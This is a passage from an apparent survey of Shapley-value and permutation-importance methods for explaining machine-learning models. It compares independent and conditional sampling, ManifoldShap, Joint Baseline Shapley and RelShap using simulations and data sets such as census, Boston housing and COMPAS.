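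The theorem does not specify which baseline to use. A lender might choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit. A careless choice can give misleading attributions, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with a baseline of all zeros. When they recoded gender so that zero stood for women instead of men, the attribution of gender for the same man went from 0 to −10, although the two models were equivalent. Averaging over a population removes the dependence on a single record, but the user still has to choose the population.

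### Conditional averages from sparse data

Conditional sampling needs records that share the kept values, and most data sets have few. Sundararajan and Najmi averaged the model's output over matching training records, and keeping more features leaves fewer matches. If each of the input's values is unique in the data, keeping any one feature leaves only the input's own record, so v already equals the prediction. The first feature added therefore gets credit for the whole difference between the prediction and the model's average output, and the rest get none. Shapley values average over every order in which features can be added, so each feature comes first equally often, and with ten features each gets a tenth of the difference.

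Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data cover 442 patients, and the model's three non-zero coefficients were 399 for body mass index, 291 for one blood serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. Across 20 explained patients, the attributions of body mass index varied more than those of sex. They report that a tiny amount of noise in the data makes the attributions of all ten features identical. The noise makes every value unique but hardly changes any patient's prediction.

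Looser matching helps somewhat. In one test, two records counted as matching if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other on each kept feature. The attributions changed with the tolerance, and the test gave no clear way to choose it. Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, a height few others share exactly. Accepting heights within 0.025 feet finds more people, but matching on many features at once soon leaves none.

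The sparsity result therefore counts against one way of estimating conditional averages, not against conditional sampling itself. A generator fitted to the data doesn't need exact matches, but it must supply the removed features for every possible set of kept features. Ten features allow 1,022 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. Outside simulations, nobody knows the true conditional distributions, so a user has little to check the generator against. Sarpong and Commey identify this as the drawback of staying close to the data: it requires a second model, which itself needs validating. Independent sampling doesn't need a second model, because it draws the removed features from stored records.

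Perfect knowledge of the conditional distributions would still leave one difference. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study how much v can change when the explained input changes slightly. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the same limit holds for v under independent sampling. Under conditional sampling the limit rises to

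L + 2BM

where B is the largest size the output can reach and M measures how quickly the distribution of the removed features shifts with the kept values. For two normal features with variance 1, their formula puts M at about 1.5 when the correlation is 0.9 and about 5 when it is 0.99. These are ceilings, and actual changes may be much smaller. But when features are closely related, two nearly identical patients could get quite different conditional attributions.

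### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues (2020) accept the dummy axiom for some purposes but not as a general rule. They call independent sampling "true to the model" and conditional sampling "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the application. They illustrate the difference with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where all features average zero. Independent sampling returns the coefficients 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9, conditional sampling gives 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so the correlated pair share their credit almost equally.

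Chen and colleagues support being true to the model with their LendingClub experiment, which represents the situation of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The benefit of following the feature ranking obtained by drawing removed features independently varied widely between applicants, since those already near the average had little left to change. They conclude that being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI.

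The leukaemia experiment is their case for the data side, but it supports conditional sampling less than it first seems to. The elastic net with independent sampling did about as well in far less time, so they call the choice clear. In effect, they recommend changing the model rather than the generator.

Only someone who is free to choose the model can use that remedy. An auditor with a finished credit model, for example, can't retrain it to make the attributions more informative about the population. The experiment also used linear models and a simulated drug response that was itself a sum of gene activities, so it didn't test how well the remedy works when genes act in combination. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could instead rewrite the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The two sampling rules would then be equivalent, and no generated input would be unrealistic.

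Attributions may also be easier to understand when removed features are drawn independently. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the variant that draws every removed feature separately as the clearest. This variant also breaks the most correlations, including those among the removed features, so its high rating does not show that its inputs are sensible.

### Outputs the model never learned to give

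The main objection to drawing removed features independently is that it queries the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues against using attributions that depend on such inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with images. Suppose a classifier tends to label any picture with many random black pixels a dog, and the generator removes pixels by turning them black. The explanation of a real dog picture may then depend heavily on how the classifier reacts to black pixels.

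Even when a model performs well on real data, drawing removed features independently can produce attributions far from those of the function it was meant to learn. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this happening with a model that matches the true function everywhere in the data but departs from it elsewhere. According to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), nothing indicates how a model that has learned only from observation will behave when a method probes it with inputs absent from the data.

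Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use independent sampling to measure how features work together. They answer the objection that this produces unrealistic inputs by arguing that the model's behaviour on such inputs is part of what an intervention measures, not an approximation error. The model applies the same function to a mansion at the price of a small flat as to any other house, so an absurd result still shows how the model behaves. A typing error could produce such an input, and whoever is responsible for the model may want to know how it would respond.

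This defence is sound if the question is about functional use, but it fails for someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular output in ordinary operation. In the example of the two sensors that always agree, four models gave identical outputs on every record. Drawing removed features independently still produced different attributions for them, because the models differed in their outputs for the two combinations of readings where the sensors disagree, which never occur.

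Lin and colleagues show how large such differences can become. Take two models that agree on every realistic input, with outputs between −B and B. For a given kept set, their value functions can differ by at most

2B · (1 − Q)

where Q is the share of generated inputs that are realistic. With one sensor kept, independent sampling produces a realistic pair half the time, so Q is 1/2. Under exact conditional sampling Q is 1 and the difference disappears. Lin and colleagues consider it perhaps reasonable to demand equal attributions for models that agree on all realistic inputs, and independent sampling can't promise that.

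The problem also arises beyond the example of invented sensors, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) analyses a family of such models. As the differences between their outputs on the data shrink, their conditional attributions converge, but their independent attributions can remain different.

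Defenders of independent sampling can argue that a model that returns the first sensor should get different attributions from one that returns the second, because an engineer about to replace one of the sensors needs to know which one the model uses. The result for the erratic model is harder to defend. At (1, 1) its second sensor gets −1, but it would get 1/4 if the model returned 0 instead of 5 for the pair (1, 0), which the machine has never produced. An engineer might take the −1 to mean that a reading of 1 goes with a lower output, when in the data it always goes with a higher one.

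## The case for drawing removed features to fit the kept ones

An engineer has little use for an explanation that depends on sensor readings the machine never produces. Supporters of conditional sampling generalise from cases like this, arguing that a model relies on a feature only to the extent that the feature affects its output for inputs that could occur.

Training corrects a model's outputs only on real records. The model's outputs on other inputs depend on its type, its random starting values and other details of the fitting procedure. A developer could refit the model without losing accuracy and get quite different outputs on those inputs. In use, the model also receives only real inputs, so a lender's decisions don't depend on how it would respond to an applicant who could not exist.

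The argument holds only if the inputs the model receives in use resemble its training inputs, with no typing errors or readings from broken sensors. Even then, experiments are needed to determine whether accidental effects of fitting the model are large enough to change a feature ranking.

### What shuffling a column does to a ranking

Much of the evidence concerns permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. It measures how much a model's error grows when someone shuffles one feature's column and leaves the other columns alone:

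importance of feature j = Σ [ L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − L(y, f(x)) ]

The sum runs over the records, y is the recorded outcome, and L is a loss such as the squared error. This is independent sampling with a single feature removed, except that the score is a change in error across a data set, not a share of one prediction. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

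To find out what such predictions do to a ranking, they simulated data from a known formula:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Every feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and his colleagues drew 2,000 records, fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, and repeated the simulation many times. Without correlation, the features ranked in order of their coefficients in all three models. At 0.9 the linear model's ranking stayed the same, but in the forest and the network x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. In a variant with lower coefficients for x₁ and x₂, using more records removed the inflation in their ranking when the correlation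 was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

Such a ranking could mislead an analyst who repeatedly drops the least important feature. The analyst would keep both correlated features, although each adds little to the other, and drop more useful ones.

A simpler simulation shows why the forest makes this error. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so the records lie along a diagonal band, and hardly any have one high and one low value. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the space of inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same box. A box that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some records, which can come from either end of the band. For an input with low x₁ and high x₂, some trees therefore predict from records where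 both are low, and others from records where both are high. The forest's average is in between, so raising x₂ alone raises the output. Inside the band, the forest's predictions are much closer to the true relationship.

The neural networks were erratic rather than consistently biased. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks of the same design in this setting, the networks' outputs differed from one another far more outside the data, where there were no records to learn from, than within it. This is good evidence that outputs outside the data are accidental. The linear model avoided this problem because its response to a feature is the same everywhere, as was the true response in this simulation.

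A defender of independent sampling can accept all of this. The fitted forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a method that reports functional use is right to give x₂ some importance. Hooker and colleagues do not dispute this. They treat importance as an estimate of what the same calculation would give on the true relationship, and distinguish this aim from a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given. Their simulations therefore show that shuffling can misrepresent the relationship a model was meant to learn. For someone explaining the forest itself, the relevant finding is that most of its response to x₂ occurs where there are no records, so the forest uses x₂ much less on realistic inputs than shuffling suggests.

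They expect LIME to be less affected, since it queries the model close to the input it is explaining. But nearby inputs can still be unlike real data, as in COMPAS, where LIME's generated records differed clearly from the real ones.

### Shuffling within limits

Hooker and colleagues recommend two remedies. An analyst can draw the feature's new values to fit the rest of the record, or can fit a new model after dropping or shuffling the feature. They consider it best to do both. With squared error and a model that has learned the true relationship, all these measures have the same target:

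average of ( f(X) − E[ f(X) | every feature except j ] )²

This is the quantity that gave x₁ a score of 0.76 in the earlier three-feature example, and it measures functional use on realistic inputs.

Refitting a model after shuffling a feature can considerably change how features rank in importance. In records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important to a random forest under ordinary shuffling, but quite unimportant when researchers refitted the forest after the shuffle. But refitting can make uninformative features look useful. The researchers added features that were correlated with the real ones but gave no further information about the outcome, then tested whether the additions improved the model. A sound test at the usual threshold would wrongly find an improvement 5 per cent of the time. Shuffling the extra features and refitting gave many more false positives in many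 settings, while drawing replacements from the true conditional distribution kept the rate near 5 per cent. Refitting also describes a new model, which is why retraining was dropped from IME. The remaining remedy for explaining a finished model is to draw replacement values that fit the kept features.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to limit the shuffle. One builds on conditional model reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019. It predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors among the records, and adds them back to the predictions. Suppose the predicted price of a 300-square-metre house is €880,000, the average for that size, but the house costs €900,000, so the error is €20,000. If the shuffle replaces that error with another house's error of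 −€30,000, the model receives 300 square metres at €850,000, which is plausible. But if a flat with a predicted price of €150,000 gets a mansion's error of −€100,000, its price becomes an implausible €50,000.

To prevent this, they first convert each feature to normal scores by replacing each value with its rank in the column, and each rank with the matching point on a bell curve. They shuffle the errors on this scale and convert back, so every new price stays within the range of recorded prices. The new records follow exactly the same distribution as the old ones if the converted features are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula), but real data may not meet this condition.

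Their second proposal applies the same conversion to knockoffs. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations among the originals, and statisticians generate them without using the outcome. The third proposal builds on the small steps of accumulated local effects. One index averages the squared changes in output over these steps, and another averages the squared slopes.

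They tested the proposals on Hooker's ten-feature formula. Since the formula is known, they could calculate the importance that a perfect model would have if every replacement value fitted its record:

| Feature | Coefficient | Importance, x₁ and x₂ independent | Importance, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
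| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

The small rises from x₃ downwards cannot come from the correlation, which does not involve those features. With conditional model reliance on the normal scale, the linear model and the neural network nearly matched the last column, and the forest varied more. Gaussian knockoffs gave similar results. Ordinary shuffling overstated reliance on x₁ and x₂ only for the forest, whereas in the original experiment it also did so for the network. The new network explained 99 per cent of the variance in fresh data, and fitting a linear formula this closely may have made it extrapolate like a linear model.

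The table also shows that drawing values that fit changes what is measured. Hooker and his colleagues had faulted shuffling for departing from the order of the coefficients. With values that fit, x₁ and x₂ fall to a fifth of their former importance and drop below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large. For anyone who wants the order of the coefficients, the method now understates x₁ and x₂ where shuffling overstated them, and Zhu and Apley object to this understatement.

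The indices built on small steps did not reproduce the last column. The size of the first index depends on the step length. For a coefficient of 1 and ten equal steps, each step changes the output by 0.1, so the index is about 0.01 on the table's scale instead of 0.167. Borgonovo and colleagues say that extrapolation still affects this index. The slope index gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if there were no correlation. It is better seen as an answer to Zhu and Apley's question, since for a linear model it is their measure divided by the output variance.

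On real data the effects can be much larger. The Boston housing data describe 506 areas by 13 features, and house values, in thousands of dollars, average 22.5 with a variance of about 84. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of two features. It explained 92 per cent of the variance in test data, more than their network or forest. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the regression's mean squared error by about 220, so this feature ranked as the most important. With conditional model reliance on the normal scale, the increase was only 0.72, and highway access and property tax ranked highest. Knockoffs reduced the increase only to 54.

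Part of the fall must come from the change of question, as it did for x₁ in the table. But an increase of 220 cannot reflect the market, because guessing the average value for every house would give a mean squared error of only 84.

The SHAP values for the same regression were just as extreme. For one house with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, property tax received an attribution of 448. If the average prediction is close to the average value, the other features' attributions must add up to about −464 to bring the total back to 6.0. The regression predicted about −1,000 for one of the spliced inputs used to compute these attributions. It does return that output, so the attribution is correct as a report of functional use, but it does not help a reader understand why the prediction was 6.0.

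The forest was the least affected of the three models on these data, although it had been the most consistently biased in the simulation. A forest can only average outcomes from its training records, so it cannot predict −1,000 however odd the input, whereas a model that includes products of features has no such limit. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a particular type of model is safe from extrapolation, and a linear model is safe only if it has no products or other curved terms.

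### On-manifold Shapley values

Conditional permutation importance removes one feature and keeps all the others. Shapley values also need outputs for small sets of kept features, and SHAP's formal definition specifies conditional sampling for these too. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* calls Shapley values computed this way on-manifold Shapley values. If d hidden quantities determine n features, apart from a little noise, the features satisfy n − d equations, and realistic inputs form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all combinations. Conditional sampling averages the model's output only over inputs on that surface, whereas inputs spliced from two records usually break the equations and fall outside the surface.

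Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from US census records. If the calculation keeps marital status at "never married" and removes the person's relationship to the household, independent sampling can draw "husband" from another record. They trained a neural network on these records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Averaged over the population, independent sampling gave marital status more credit than relationship, while conditional sampling gave them equal credit because the two are closely tied. Independent sampling overstated marital status only if credit is meant to measure the information a feature carries, since the network may well use marital status more than relationship.

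*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* reports a second experiment on the census data, in which independent sampling missed a feature. The experiment compared a network trained to predict income with a version trained further, with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network gave the same prediction as the old one for more than 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate. Independent sampling gave sex an attribution of zero in the new network, while conditional sampling explained the two networks similarly.

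They also tested outlier detection on 10,000 simulated records with 20 features. In an ordinary record, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. One record in a hundred is an outlier, in which the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model that detects unusual records, classified every record correctly. An explanation of an outlier counted as wrong if the first five features did not have the five highest attributions. With independent sampling, explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling from the true distributions produced far fewer errors.

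The researchers blame uncontrolled model behaviour, but the generator causes part of the failure. Splicing a record of zeros with a record of ones produces a real outlier, and the forest correctly flags it. Because the generator has filled the comparison group with these outliers, v is already high before any of the five suspicious features joins the kept set, which leaves less for those features to add. Independent sampling can therefore mislead even when the model behaves sensibly on every input.

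Averaging attributions over a population can expose a similar distortion. If each attribution explains the probability that the model gives to the correct class, each feature's average is its share of the accuracy the model gains from its features. For a network that classified abalone, a shellfish, as younger or older than the median age, independent sampling gave one feature a large negative share, as if the network would be more accurate without it. The features were mostly weights and lengths, so combining values from different animals rarely produced a realistic input. Conditional sampling gave every feature a positive share.

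The remaining experiment tested what conditional attributions measure. The researchers trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. With ten yes/no features, they could find real records that matched the kept values. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions but not with its independent ones. The agreement follows from the definition of conditional attributions when the model is accurate. If a model returns the true probability of the outcome, its average over inputs that match the kept values is the true probability given those values. Conditional attributions of an accurate model therefore show how well each feature predicts the outcome, even if the model does not need that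 feature.

### Credit for features the model never reads

Defenders of independent sampling object to crediting a feature the model never uses, such as x₂, which scored 0.675 in the earlier example.

Supporters reply that the credit is real because information from the unread feature reaches the output through correlated features. They add that "never reads" describes how the function is written, which can change while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose that, for realistic inputs, we can calculate gender from the other features, as gender = ψ(the others). Replacing gender with ψ(the others) throughout the model gives a new function that does not mention gender but returns the same output for every realistic person. Independent sampling gives gender zero attribution in the new function, while conditional sampling gives it the same attribution in both. *Shapley explainability on the data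 manifold* describes conditional attributions as representing dependence on "the information content of each feature".

The reply gives auditors a good reason not to accept a zero attribution at face value. The census network with the penalty would have passed a check based on independent sampling, although its predictions were almost the same as without it. If the original decisions favoured men, nearly all of that advantage would remain. The penalty does make the outputs more similar for two people who differ only in sex, which some laws require, but an auditor can learn very little from this about who gets which decisions.

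A non-zero score is still not evidence of wrongdoing, as Frye and colleagues show with two simulated data sets on university admissions. In the first, women were admitted less often only because more of them applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that were missing from the records. The admission rates were nearly the same, at 62 per cent for men and 38 per cent for women in the first data set, and 64 and 36 per cent in the second. When Frye and colleagues trained a classifier on each data set, ordinary Shapley values could not be used to distinguish the fair process from the unfair one, even with conditional sampling.

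Their solution is to restrict the orders in which features join. If department always joins before gender, gender gets credit only for what it adds once department is known. That credit was zero for the fair data and non-zero for the unfair data. Order also matters in the earlier example, where the unread x₂ gets 0 if x₁ always joins first, 1.35 if x₂ always does, and 0.675 when the two orders are averaged. An auditor who restricts the orders has to decide which routes to the output are acceptable, and that can't be determined from the data. Conditional sampling can reveal that decisions follow gender, but whether they do so unfairly depends on the auditor's judgement.

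The reply is much weaker in debugging, because correcting a feature the model never uses doesn't change its output. A high conditional attribution for x₂ could lead an engineer to recalibrate a sensor unrelated to the fault. Independent sampling avoids this mistake but can produce scores based on unrealistic inputs, like the 448 for property tax.

Conditional permutation importance avoids both problems. Its new values fit the rest of each record, and replacing a feature the model never uses leaves every output unchanged, so that feature's importance is exactly zero. Unused features get credit only when a method also removes features the model does use, as Shapley values require. But closely correlated features can both score near zero, as the two sensors did, so Hooker and colleagues advise removing such features together as well as separately.

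## Middle positions, and the view that no sampling rule is adequate

Shapley values add up to a fixed total, so they can't lose the credit for two closely related features, as conditional permutation importance can. Some researchers have therefore looked for a value function that also gives Shapley values the advantages of conditional permutation importance, which scores a feature zero if the model ignores it and isn't affected by outputs on impossible inputs.

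No value function can always prevent impossible inputs from influencing the attributions and also give zero to every feature the model ignores. Every compromise therefore gives something up, and the proposals differ mainly in what they give up. For example, suppose one model returns the first of the two sensors that always agree, and another model returns the second. The models give the same output on every record that can occur, so if impossible inputs have no influence, both models must get the same attributions. But each model ignores one sensor, which must score zero in that model. Both sensors would then score zero in both models, which contradicts the requirement that their scores add up to 1/2.

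### Weighting outputs by density

Joint Baseline Shapley, introduced in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiplies each output by how common the input is. Like Baseline Shapley, it uses a single baseline record, b, and it sets

v(S) = f(z) · p(z), where z equals x on the features in S and b on all the others

Here p(z) is the density of the data at z. A 300-square-metre house at €150,000 has a density close to zero, so the model's output for it gets almost no weight, even if that output is absurd. A second version averages over many baselines.

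The researchers prove that the product of output and density is the only value function v that satisfies their axioms. The axioms require linearity, symmetry and a dummy rule, and v(S) must depend only on inputs that share the kept values. The axioms also require robustness, which means that if two models' outputs, weighted by density, never differ by more than ε, their value functions may differ by at most a constant times ε. Where the density is below 0.01, two models' outputs can differ by a full unit and still count as less than 0.01 apart.

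Two of the familiar properties change meaning. A feature now counts as a dummy only if neither the output nor the density depends on it, so a feature that correlates with others is never a dummy, because it always affects the density. The scores now add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b) instead of a difference in outputs, so they explain the product of output and density rather than the prediction.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives a counterexample to Joint Baseline Shapley, which explains the model's output multiplied by the data density. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model be f = exp(x₁²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) · exp(−x₂²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone. As a result, x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ gets zero for every input, even though x₁ is the only feature the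 model uses. Adding a constant to the model can also reorder the features. If a developer adds 10 to every prediction, attributions under independent or conditional sampling stay the same, but Joint Baseline Shapley adds ten times the attributions of the density itself.

Joint Baseline Shapley is robust to changes in how a model responds to unrealistic inputs. In one test, the researchers trained a network to predict income from US census records, with a dependence on sex built in. They then retrained it to respond to sex in the opposite direction on unrealistic inputs. The original and retrained networks agreed on more than 99 per cent of test records. The average attribution to sex fell sharply with independent sampling and by more than half with two estimates of conditional sampling, but only slightly with Joint Baseline Shapley.

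The result for conditional sampling is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that exact conditional attributions are equal for models that agree on all realistic inputs. The robustness axiom is stricter because it also covers rare inputs that do occur. When the kept values are themselves rare, a conditional average depends entirely on rare records, and changing the model on those records can change the average a lot. Multiplying by the density avoids this, but the resulting attributions give little information about people with unusual records, who may most want an explanation.

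To estimate the density, the researchers trained a classifier to tell real records from generated noise and converted its output into a density. This is faster than learning conditional distributions. For a set of photographs, training the classifier took 74 seconds, against 2,976 for a second model that estimates conditional averages. They then deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how fast the output fell, using the area under the curve, where lower is better. Joint Baseline Shapley did best on output times density, at 0.207 against 0.27 for ordinary baseline Shapley. Ordinary baseline Shapley did better on the model's output alone, at 0.504 against 0.549, which is the more relevant comparison for someone who wants to know what moved the prediction.

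### Discarding implausible splices

ManifoldShap generates inputs as independent sampling does, throws away those outside a plausible region Z, and averages the model's output over the rest:

v(S) = average of f(x on S, r on all others) over generated records r for which this input lies in Z

In the earlier table of houses, keeping the size of 300 square metres and removing the price gave one plausible house and three implausible ones. If Z excludes those three, v is the model's output for the remaining house, which has 300 square metres and a price of €850,000. Unlike Joint Baseline Shapley, the method averages outputs without weighting them by density, so the scores are in the model's units.

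The researchers define Z as either the set of inputs whose density exceeds a threshold or the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent. A user can also train a classifier to separate real records from altered ones. All three options only require classifying an input as inside or outside Z, which is easier than estimating its density accurately or learning how to fill in every possible set of removed features. The researchers also prove that, among all sampling distributions that stay within Z, theirs is the closest to independent sampling.

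The size of the region determines where the result falls between those of the two sampling rules. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁, the correlation is 0.9 and the input is (1, 1.5). If x₂ is kept at 1.5 and Z is the smallest region holding 99.9 per cent of the population, x₁ can range from −0.13 to 2.83. Population draws of x₁ within that range average 0.71. If Z holds only 95 per cent, the range narrows to 0.51 to 2.19 and the average rises to 1.08.

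| Sampling rule | v with only x₂ kept | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap, 99.9 per cent region | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| ManifoldShap, 95 per cent region | 1.08 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 1.35 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

The feature the model uses ranks first with the larger region and second with the smaller one. Neither percentage is better justified as the cutoff for plausible inputs, so a user who reports a ManifoldShap ranking should also report how it changes with the size of the region.

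ManifoldShap keeps linearity, and its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output inside Z. The dummy axiom holds only when the feature in question does not affect whether an input lies in Z, a condition that correlated data rarely meet. In the example, Z is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, so x₂ affects whether an input lies in Z and the axiom fails. Symmetry holds only when the model, the density and Z are all symmetric in the two features.

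The researchers defend the loss of the dummy axiom with an argument close to the one about rewriting a model without gender. Let h equal f inside Z and zero outside. The two functions give the same output on every plausible input, but h depends on x₂, so a score of zero for x₂ would be misleading for h. However, a score above zero would be just as misleading for f, which does not depend on x₂. The argument shows only that a function's outputs on plausible inputs do not determine which features it depends on.

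In a test with two features at a correlation of 0.85, the model's output was simply the first feature, and the researchers explained 500 inputs. ManifoldShap ranked the second feature first for 4 per cent of them, the many-baseline version of Joint Baseline Shapley for about 20 per cent, conditional sampling for more than 30 per cent and independent sampling for none. The researchers then added five times the second feature to the output, but only outside the region holding 99.9 per cent of the data. Independent sampling now ranked the second feature first for more than half the inputs, and ManifoldShap for about 10 per cent. If ManifoldShap had used exactly the region where the output was unchanged, its figure would have stayed at 4 per cent, so the rise probably comes from errors in estimating that region.

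A second test used the COMPAS records, with a classifier that used only race inside Z and only two invented columns outside it. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of 500 defendants and never ranked an invented column first. With independent sampling, conditional sampling and the density-weighted method, an invented column came first more often than race. ManifoldShap had a large advantage because it used Z to choose which inputs to discard, and Z also determined when the classifier switched columns. An auditor facing a deceptive model would have to guess where it switches.

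The method also needs some of the generated inputs to fall inside Z. Few do if the data are sparse or lie close to a thin surface, and the researchers found that the attributions then differ more from those given by independent sampling. When an exact equation links the features, as it links body mass index to height and weight, almost no spliced input falls inside Z.

### Admitting only what a database allows

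Exact rules are easier to enforce than to estimate. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) takes them from the database that produced the training table. It mainly uses functional dependencies, which are rules that the value of one column fixes the value of another. For example, age determines life stage if people of the same age always have the same life stage, such as "middle" for every 35-year-old. RelShap finds these rules in the database's design, the query that built the table and the records, and a user checks them. Whenever age is kept, RelShap fills in the matching life stage. It can also apply rules about permitted ranges and forbidden combinations, and it works with Kernel SHAP or other ways of choosing which columns to keep.

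Their example is a loan applicant aged 35, self-employed, in middle life, with transactions totalling 119. A boosted-tree model rejects the application. If only age is kept and the rest comes from a 63-year-old in the background set, the model receives different inputs under different rules:

| Method | Age | Life stage | Employment | Total transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 35 | older | unemployed | 114 |
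| RelShap, functional dependencies | 35 | middle | unemployed | 114 |
| RelShap, also tracing source records | 35 | middle | self-employed | 119 |

Kernel SHAP gives life stage the largest attribution, +0.2299. Both versions of RelShap give it exactly 0 and rank age first. Lee and colleagues calculated every attribution over all background records and all sets of kept features, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Adding life stage changes nothing once age is kept, so life stage can receive credit only in orders where it is added before age. Lee and colleagues warn that its score may not be zero in other cases.

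The last row of the table is suspect because the applicant is the only 35-year-old in the data. Tracing source records therefore replaces employment and transactions with his own values, and age alone yields the full prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi found this problem with unique values in sparse data. Adding a second 35-year-old with a different job would remove the effect without any change to the model. Functional dependencies discovered from records carry a milder form of this risk, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that small samples can produce spurious dependencies.

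RelShap also does not exclude inputs that are merely implausible. No database rule forbids a mansion priced like a small flat, so the large house in the earlier example would still produce the same three odd combinations.

### What the controlled loan test measures

Lee and colleagues reduced the loan problem to age and life stage and wrote the model themselves, so they could compare methods against a known answer. The model returns 1 if age is over 50 and 0 otherwise. If age and life stage don't match, it adds δ times a constant of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the life stage. They raised δ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. Because age and life stage always match in the data, the added term can affect only generated inputs.

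| Method | Share of kept sets that broke the age rule | Effect of raising δ |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% | life stage ranks first increasingly often |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% | smaller, but life stage ranks first for many inputs |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% | smaller, but life stage ranks first for many inputs |
| RelShap | 0% | none, and age always ranks first |

According to the abstract, RelShap identifies the dominant feature where the other methods do not. The results are less one-sided, since all three other methods ranked age first more often than life stage. Conditional SHAP's errors come partly from estimating the conditional distribution, since an exact one would never pair an age with the wrong life stage.

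The known answer in this test is what the model uses on valid records. Lee and colleagues also describe their explanations as more faithful to the process that generated the data, which is a different standard. The test can't separate the two standards, because the model uses age and age also determines the other column.

With two such columns, RelShap could hardly have failed. Keeping age supplies life stage too, so v with age alone already equals the prediction f(x). The attributions are therefore

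φ(age) = ½ · ( f(x) − v(none) ) + ½ · ( f(x) − v(life stage) )

φ(life stage) = ½ · ( v(life stage) − v(none) )

If the model returns only 0 or 1 on valid records, the first is never smaller in size than the second, whichever of the two columns the model reads.

A stricter test would use a model that reads only the derived column, and their appendix contains the formulas for one. Let x₁ be a whole number from 1 to 8, with each value equally likely, and let x₂ be half of x₁, rounded up. Suppose the model returns x₂ and ignores x₁. At x₁ = 8, the output is 4 and the average output is 2.5. Kernel SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂, while RelShap gives 0.75 to each. Kernel SHAP's answer is the right one for a developer who wants to know which column the code reads, and RelShap's is wrong. RelShap's answer suits a reader who regards life stage as just another form of age.

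Lee and colleagues also applied RelShap to nine data sets with four types of model. On average, 64 to 74 per cent of the kept sets broke at least one functional dependency, depending on the data sets and how the method sampled the kept sets. The figure was about 5 per cent for one small university database. Lee and colleagues also compared the top three features before and after applying the rules, using a distance that is 0 when the two lists hold the same features and 1 when they share none. Across all settings, the average distance ranged from 0.11 for a set of employee records to 0.80 for a speed-dating study.

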